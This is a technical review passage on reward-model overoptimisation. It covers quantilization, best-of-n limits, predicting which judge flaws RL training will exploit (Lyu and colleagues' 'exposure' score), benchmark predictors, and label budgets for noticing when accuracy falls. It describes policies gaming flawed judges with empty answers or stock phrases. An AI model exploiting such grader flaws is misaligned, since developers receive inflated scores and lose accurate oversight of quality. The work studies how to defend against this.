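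Limiting harm also doesn't guarantee improvement. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simulated games, where they learned by imitating the best-scoring human demonstrations. The quantilizers did better than full optimisation of a faulty score in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations in only one, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two, including the only game where the theory guaranteed a minimum performance.

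*When to use quantilization* explains that we should expect a gain from quantilization when some actions are both fairly common and much better than average. Factual questions that the starting policy answers correctly a fifth of the time meet this condition, but obscure questions do not.

### What each limit gives up

The quantilizer requires the least information. If an error starts at rate e and the developer can tolerate it at rate t, then q = e/t is enough. For example, an error that starts at one in 10,000 stays at or below 1% with q = 1/100. The developer must know the error's starting rate, but doesn't need labels for highly optimised answers or an estimate of how good the metric is. Tuning n requires gold labels for enough top-ranked answers to include the ones that cause trouble. A limit on resampling requires an estimate of how harmful a wrong answer is, and Karwowski's rule requires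 the angle θ.

The accuracy lost by not knowing how good the metric is depends on the question. In the table below, a sound metric scores every true answer above every false one. The flawed metric, from the earlier example, gives its highest score to a false answer that appears once in 10,000 draws. The headings show the starting policy's accuracy, and the cells show accuracy after selection.

| Limit | Start 20%, sound | Start 20%, flawed | Start 1%, sound | Start 1%, flawed |
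|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 97% | 97% | 15% | 15% |
| Random pick from top 1/16 | 100% | 99.8% | 16% | 16% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 100% | 90.5% | over 99.9% | 90.5% |
| Random pick from top 1/1,000 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

With a sound metric, a sixteenfold cap lowers accuracy by at most 3 percentage points on questions that the starting policy answers correctly 20% of the time. It lowers accuracy by about 85 points on questions the policy answers correctly 1% of the time, because the cap, like a KL ceiling, also limits rare true answers. A thousandfold cap would be far better for those questions, even with the flawed metric. By 10,000 draws, though, best-of-n usually returns the false answer on both kinds of question.

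A developer could set a looser limit for harder questions, but these are often the obscure ones on which the metric is least reliable.

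## Whether the safe limit can be found before accuracy falls

These limits all work best when the developer knows roughly where accuracy starts to fall. The developer might predict that point before training, from what the metric accepts and what the model tends to write, or look for it during training by checking samples against a gold measure. A more ambitious aim is to certify a pressure budget by showing in advance that it will be safe for a new model or metric.

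### Predicting which flaw training will exploit

Lyu and colleagues planted empty answers in their small model to test a prediction. Training can reward a flawed answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they combined the two rates into one score, called exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR.

N is the number of responses per training step (256 in the reported runs), p is the share of the starting policy's responses that have the flaw, and FPR is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts responses with that flaw. If the flaw is a phrase that appears in 2.13% of the starting policy's responses, and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, training starts by rewarding about 3.3 responses with the phrase per step (256 × 0.0213 × 0.61).

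For the audit, the researchers took only 4,000 responses from each starting policy on each set of problems, about 5% as many as one training run uses. They also showed the judge each flawed string on 471 problems, which required no human labels because an empty answer is wrong for any question. They counted a flaw as exploited once the share of outputs that had the flaw, were wrong and passed the judge had risen by 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

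The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The second column below counts how often each predictor identified the flaw that spread first. The third gives the chance that a randomly chosen exploited flaw had a higher risk score than an unexploited one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It was measured on the 24 runs with the four main judges.

| Predictor | First exploited flaw identified | Exploited flaw ranked above unexploited |
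|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of writing the flaw | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The last figure is worse than guessing. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the model it was built from, yet on hard problems policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The false-positive rate separates dangerous flaws from harmless ones nearly as well as exposure does, but it is much worse at identifying which flaw will spread first.

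Ten further runs are better evidence, because the researchers recorded their predictions before training. In six, they planted only two flaws, chosen so that exposure predicted the policy would exploit one, while either the false-positive rate or the policy's own habits predicted the other. Exposure was right in all six. In the other four, a fixed rule rejected one flaw, as a patch would, and exposure was right in three. Patching the flaw that the policy had come to exploit in an earlier run delayed the first exploitation by only 10 steps in one case and 20 in another, because the policy moved on to a different flaw.

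### When exploitation starts

Exposure also predicts timing. Across the main runs, the step at which exploitation began was roughly

281 / exposure^1.03,

so doubling the exposure about halves the time. This fits a simple account in which a flaw takes over after it has collected a few hundred rewards. In one two-flaw run the formula gave step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153, and exploitation began at step 60. All six two-flaw runs stayed within their windows, but the flaw spread at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so a developer who had planned to stop at that step would have been late every time.

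No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 led to exploitation in the main runs. That threshold depends on the runs' length of 300 steps, because the formula predicts that an exposure of 0.1 would lead to exploitation at about step 3,000. Without planting, the model's exposure to these flaws was below 0.03 even for a judge that accepted all of them, which puts the predicted onset beyond step 10,000. This suggests the unplanted control runs would have stayed free of exploitation for much longer than 300 steps, if the formula holds that far outside the data and the policy's behaviour doesn't drift.

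### Hard questions and later takeovers

The training questions also affect the limit. Twelve pairs of runs shared a judge and a starting policy and differed in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs the policy exploited a flaw only on the hard problems, and the reverse never happened. Training used GRPO in its usual form, with groups of eight responses. If the judge accepts a share q of a group, an accepted response has the normalised reward, or advantage,

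(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems, which makes the advantage about 1.9. They accepted nearly two thirds of the responses to easy problems, which makes it about 0.7.

Rejected responses have a negative advantage, so a flaw becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts responses that contain it more often than the rest of the group. This is more likely on hard problems. The two sets of problems came from somewhat different sources, though, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who switches to harder questions halfway through a run could use up the safety margin without changing the metric.

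The audit did not predict what happened after the first flaw was exploited. In six runs a second flaw spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. In three of those runs it had replaced the first flaw by step 300, although its exposure before training had been only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first flaw fills most of each group, the average reward rises to that flaw's acceptance rate, so only a flaw with a higher rate can still spread. A developer would therefore have to repeat the audit on the current policy during training.

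Lyu and colleagues tested one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and looked for 14 kinds of flaw that other researchers had published. Planted strings appeared in about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs and in 3% to 3.8% in the two-flaw runs. A larger model might find flaws that nobody has listed.

It is also unclear how exposure would work for false claims. Unlike the words "Thought process:", which can earn a reward on any question, a misconception fits only a few. Suppose one training question in a thousand invites a misconception, the policy repeats it 20% of the time on that question, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The average exposure is then 0.05 per step, far below the threshold. But each time the question comes up, an average of 1.4 of its eight responses earn a reward for the falsehood. Auditing such claims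 also requires true labels, which auditing the empty answers did not.

### Reward-model benchmarks as predictors

Developers already rank reward models with benchmarks that measure how often each model scores the right answer highest among several prepared answers. If a higher rank meant that a reward model could withstand more optimisation pressure, the safe limit would be much easier to predict.

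*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 475 factual questions, and some of the wrong answers were written to contain subtle errors. Across 113 reward models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.87 with results under best-of-16, and the factual part was the best predictor. This is encouraging, but best-of-16 applies less than 2 nats of optimisation pressure.

Malik and colleagues found the benchmark less useful for reinforcement learning, which they tested with 17 reward models. Low scores identified the worst reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 mostly produced equally good policies. Some high scorers produced poor policies, mainly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. The comparison uses the best checkpoint from each run, so it doesn't show how soon the policies would have declined.

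*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used nine leading reward models to label training data for the same chatbot and collected 12,190 votes on the results. Higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse chatbots. Accuracy on a large set of human preferences predicted chatbot quality better, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was slightly higher for accuracy in each reward model's weakest categories than for its average accuracy, perhaps because training exploits any weak spot. With only nine models, though, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores did not reliably produce better models after training.

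Accuracy would be enough if errors were independent and normally distributed. Let b be the share of a high score's lead over the average that reflects real quality, as in the earlier formula. The chance that the metric ranks two random answers correctly is then

½ + arcsin(√b)/π.

At 75% accuracy, half of any lead is real, and at 90% about nine tenths is. Quality never falls under selection in this case. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) examined the same case numerically and compared it with experiments. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels and used each in turn as the gold measure for the others. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n outcomes and 0.61 with reinforcement learning outcomes. But proxies with similar accuracy behaved very differently. Quality hardly fell with one gold model, but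 with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) come closest to predicting overoptimisation itself. For 14 reward models, they measured the area between the proxy's curve and the true curve under best-of-n, as a fraction of the area under the true curve. They then tested how much of the variation in this fraction each of 16 benchmark designs could explain.

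| Right answers | Wrong answers | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 base model | 3% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 82% |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 94% |

The original RewardBench uses the design in the first row for mathematics. The human solutions were about half as long as the machine-written ones, so a reward model could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. In the last row, a reward model succeeds only if all three right answers outscore all three wrong ones.

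The 94% figure is less impressive because it is the best of 16 designs tried on 14 models, and the same design explained 84% for a second policy. The quantity also doesn't locate the turning point. With normal errors and b = ½, the true curve is half as high as the proxy's everywhere, so the measure equals 1 even though accuracy never falls. The direct measurement takes more than 500,000 sampled answers per reward model, 1,024 for each of 500 problems. That is a lot of computation, but it is possible when a program can grade the answers, and it shows the whole best-of-n curve without prediction. Frick and colleagues did this on a smaller scale, with up to 32 answers per question. On programming problems, many of the reward models chose correct answers less often as the number of candidates grew.

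### Noticing the turn during training

A developer cannot tell from the proxy score when the gold score starts to fall. In a run described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached its best gold score, 31.2%, around step 240. By step 600, the proxy score had risen to 72% while the gold score had fallen to about 28%. Without gold labels, a developer would have seen steady progress throughout those 360 steps.

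The number of labels depends on how small a fall the developer wants to notice. To compare two checkpoints with accuracies p₁ and p₂, using different questions for each, the number of labels per checkpoint is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If both checkpoints answer the same questions, only the questions whose result changes affect the comparison, so fewer labels are needed. The last column assumes that 5% of the questions change from wrong to right.

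| Accuracy falls from 80% to | Labels per checkpoint, different questions | Labels per checkpoint, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 290 | 155 |
| 75% | 1,090 | 470 |
| 78% | 6,500 | 2,350 |
| 79% | 25,600 | 8,600 |

Published experiments often use far fewer questions. Sahoo and Shenk checked their early checkpoints on 84, enough to reliably detect only a fall of about 21 points or more, so the first drop they saw, of 6 points, could easily have been chance. On the 320 questions they used before and after training, 141 answers changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. This leaves no doubt that accuracy fell, but by then it had already collapsed.

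Monitoring 20 subjects separately takes 20 times as many labels, but it can catch a collapse that the average would hide. Frequent checking also creates false alarms. With 30 independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. Requiring two alarms in a row, as Lyu and colleagues did, prevents most false alarms but delays the response.

Detecting a rise in a particular flaw takes far fewer graded outputs than detecting a fall in accuracy, because the flaw is rare at first. Lyu and colleagues graded only 200 outputs every ten steps. A sample of that size would almost never contain ten or more flawed outputs if the flaw rate were 0.5%, but nearly always would if it were 10%. This method works only for flaws that someone has already described.

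A sample without failures can also miss a rare flaw. If a flaw has rate r, the chance of missing it in n independent checks is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, so a thousand clean answers are still compatible with a flaw in 0.3% of answers. Lyu and colleagues apply the same rule to their audit. A flaw that never appeared in 4,000 responses could still have a rate of 0.075% and an exposure of 0.19. By their timing formula, such a flaw would be exploited after about 1,500 steps.

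### Disagreement between reward models

Because gold labels are expensive, researchers have looked for warning signs that don't require them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a policy's internal activations looked different for overoptimised answers than for normal ones. Its example compares eight answers of each kind, so it doesn't show how early the signal would appear or how often it would be wrong.

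The better-known idea is to train several reward models that differ only in their random starting points. Their scores should agree on answers that the training data cover well and diverge on unfamiliar ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* recommends these ensembles as a defence, and a developer could also stop training when the disagreement grows. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share errors.

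Agreement between reward models can be misleading when their errors are correlated. Suppose five reward models each have an error with standard deviation 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. Their scores then vary around their average with a standard deviation of only 0.45. A developer who treated the errors as independent would divide this by √5 and estimate that the average score's error has a standard deviation of about 0.2, when it is actually 0.92.

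The models' errors on factual questions are plausibly highly correlated, because the models have read similar text and learned from the same labels, and Yue and Vance's judges shared many errors. Disagreement can therefore reveal an unfamiliar kind of answer, but not a misconception that all the models hold. If the developer subtracts disagreement from the reward, disagreement also becomes part of the proxy, and the policy earns the most reward by finding falsehoods that all the models accept.

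### Using the same labels again

Gold labels lose value when they guide many decisions. If a developer grades 30 checkpoints on the same questions and keeps the best, some of its lead will be luck, just as it is for the top answer in best-of-n. With k candidates and n labelled questions, the chosen candidate's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by at most

√(2 ln k) / (2√n)

on average. For 30 checkpoints and 1,090 questions, this comes to 4 points. It grows very slowly with k, so choosing a stopping point once is fairly harmless. The actual excess is usually smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints get mostly the same questions right.

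Labelled accuracy becomes even less reliable if the developer repeatedly changes the reward or the settings, checks whether the labelled accuracy improved, and uses the answer to decide on the next change. After 100 such yes-or-no results, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of decisions, and the bound on the error for the same 1,090 questions rises to 18 points. That is a worst case, but the developer could not tell from the labelled accuracy alone how close the actual error is to the bound.

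*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports such a case. Researchers used several programs to improve an AI agent on one set of computer tasks, then introduced a second set. The agent improved by one of the programs, GEPA, gained a lot on the original tasks, but the gains carried over weakly or not at all. A developer can protect against this by keeping a separate set of labelled questions and using it only once, after making all the decisions.

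### Certifying a budget for the next model

For selection methods, a developer can bound how common an error will become. Best-of-k and the quantilizer with q = 1/k make any kind of answer at most k times as common. If m labelled answers from the starting policy contain no example of a certain error, that error's rate after selection is at most about 3k/m, with 95% confidence. To show that the rate will stay below 1%, the developer needs about 4,800 labelled answers without the error for best-of-16, and about 300,000 for best-of-1,000. The bound holds for every metric, so the developer can change the metric without labelling more answers, but needs new labels if the starting policy changes.

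Reinforcement learning has no such cap. The rule that ties the KL budget to the amount of preference data doesn't give the budget's size, and the angle-based stopping rule requires an angle that nobody can measure for a language model.

The alternative is to find the turning point for one model and reuse it for others. Gao and colleagues found nearly the same turning point for the two policy sizes they compared, but they note that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of the set-up. Pan and colleagues (2022) give a stronger reason for caution. In some of their simulated tasks, which used hand-made proxies, true reward dropped abruptly once agents passed a certain level of capability. If language models behaved like this, a larger model could be unsafe at a limit that had been safe for several smaller ones. However, their agents were not language models,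 and Gao's result is the only direct comparison here of turning points across policy sizes.

More recent evidence suggests that the safe limit on optimisation depends on the particular pair of policy and metric. Malik and colleagues found that good reward models failed with policies from a different base model. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges released in 2026 by the same developer. The first accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of problems, and the second never did. An amount of optimisation that was safe with the second judge could therefore fail quickly with the first.

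One objection to looking for the turning point at all is that finding it requires the gold measure, and a developer who has the gold measure could train on it instead of the proxy. In Kenton's experiment, training on the answer key produced higher accuracy than training on the judge, with or without a critic.

The usual reply is that deciding when to stop takes far fewer labels than training does. Gao's results support this, since reward models trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, while about 1,090 labels per checkpoint can reveal a 5-point fall in accuracy. But the number of labels saved depends on how often the developer checks. A training run like Lyu's uses 76,800 rewards. With 1,090 fresh labels per check, five checks would take 7% of that number, and checking every ten steps would take 43%. A developer who checks that often and pays people for every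 label might do better to spend much of the money on training.

A developer can avoid this expense by using questions with answer keys, which let them grade as many answers as they like. But the developer wants to use the metric on questions without keys, and the turning point found with keys applies to those questions only if the metric makes the same kinds of mistake on both. Checking this requires labels for a sample of the questions without keys. The developer can often pay experts for these labels, but where nobody can tell whether an answer is true, collecting more labels will not show when to stop optimising.
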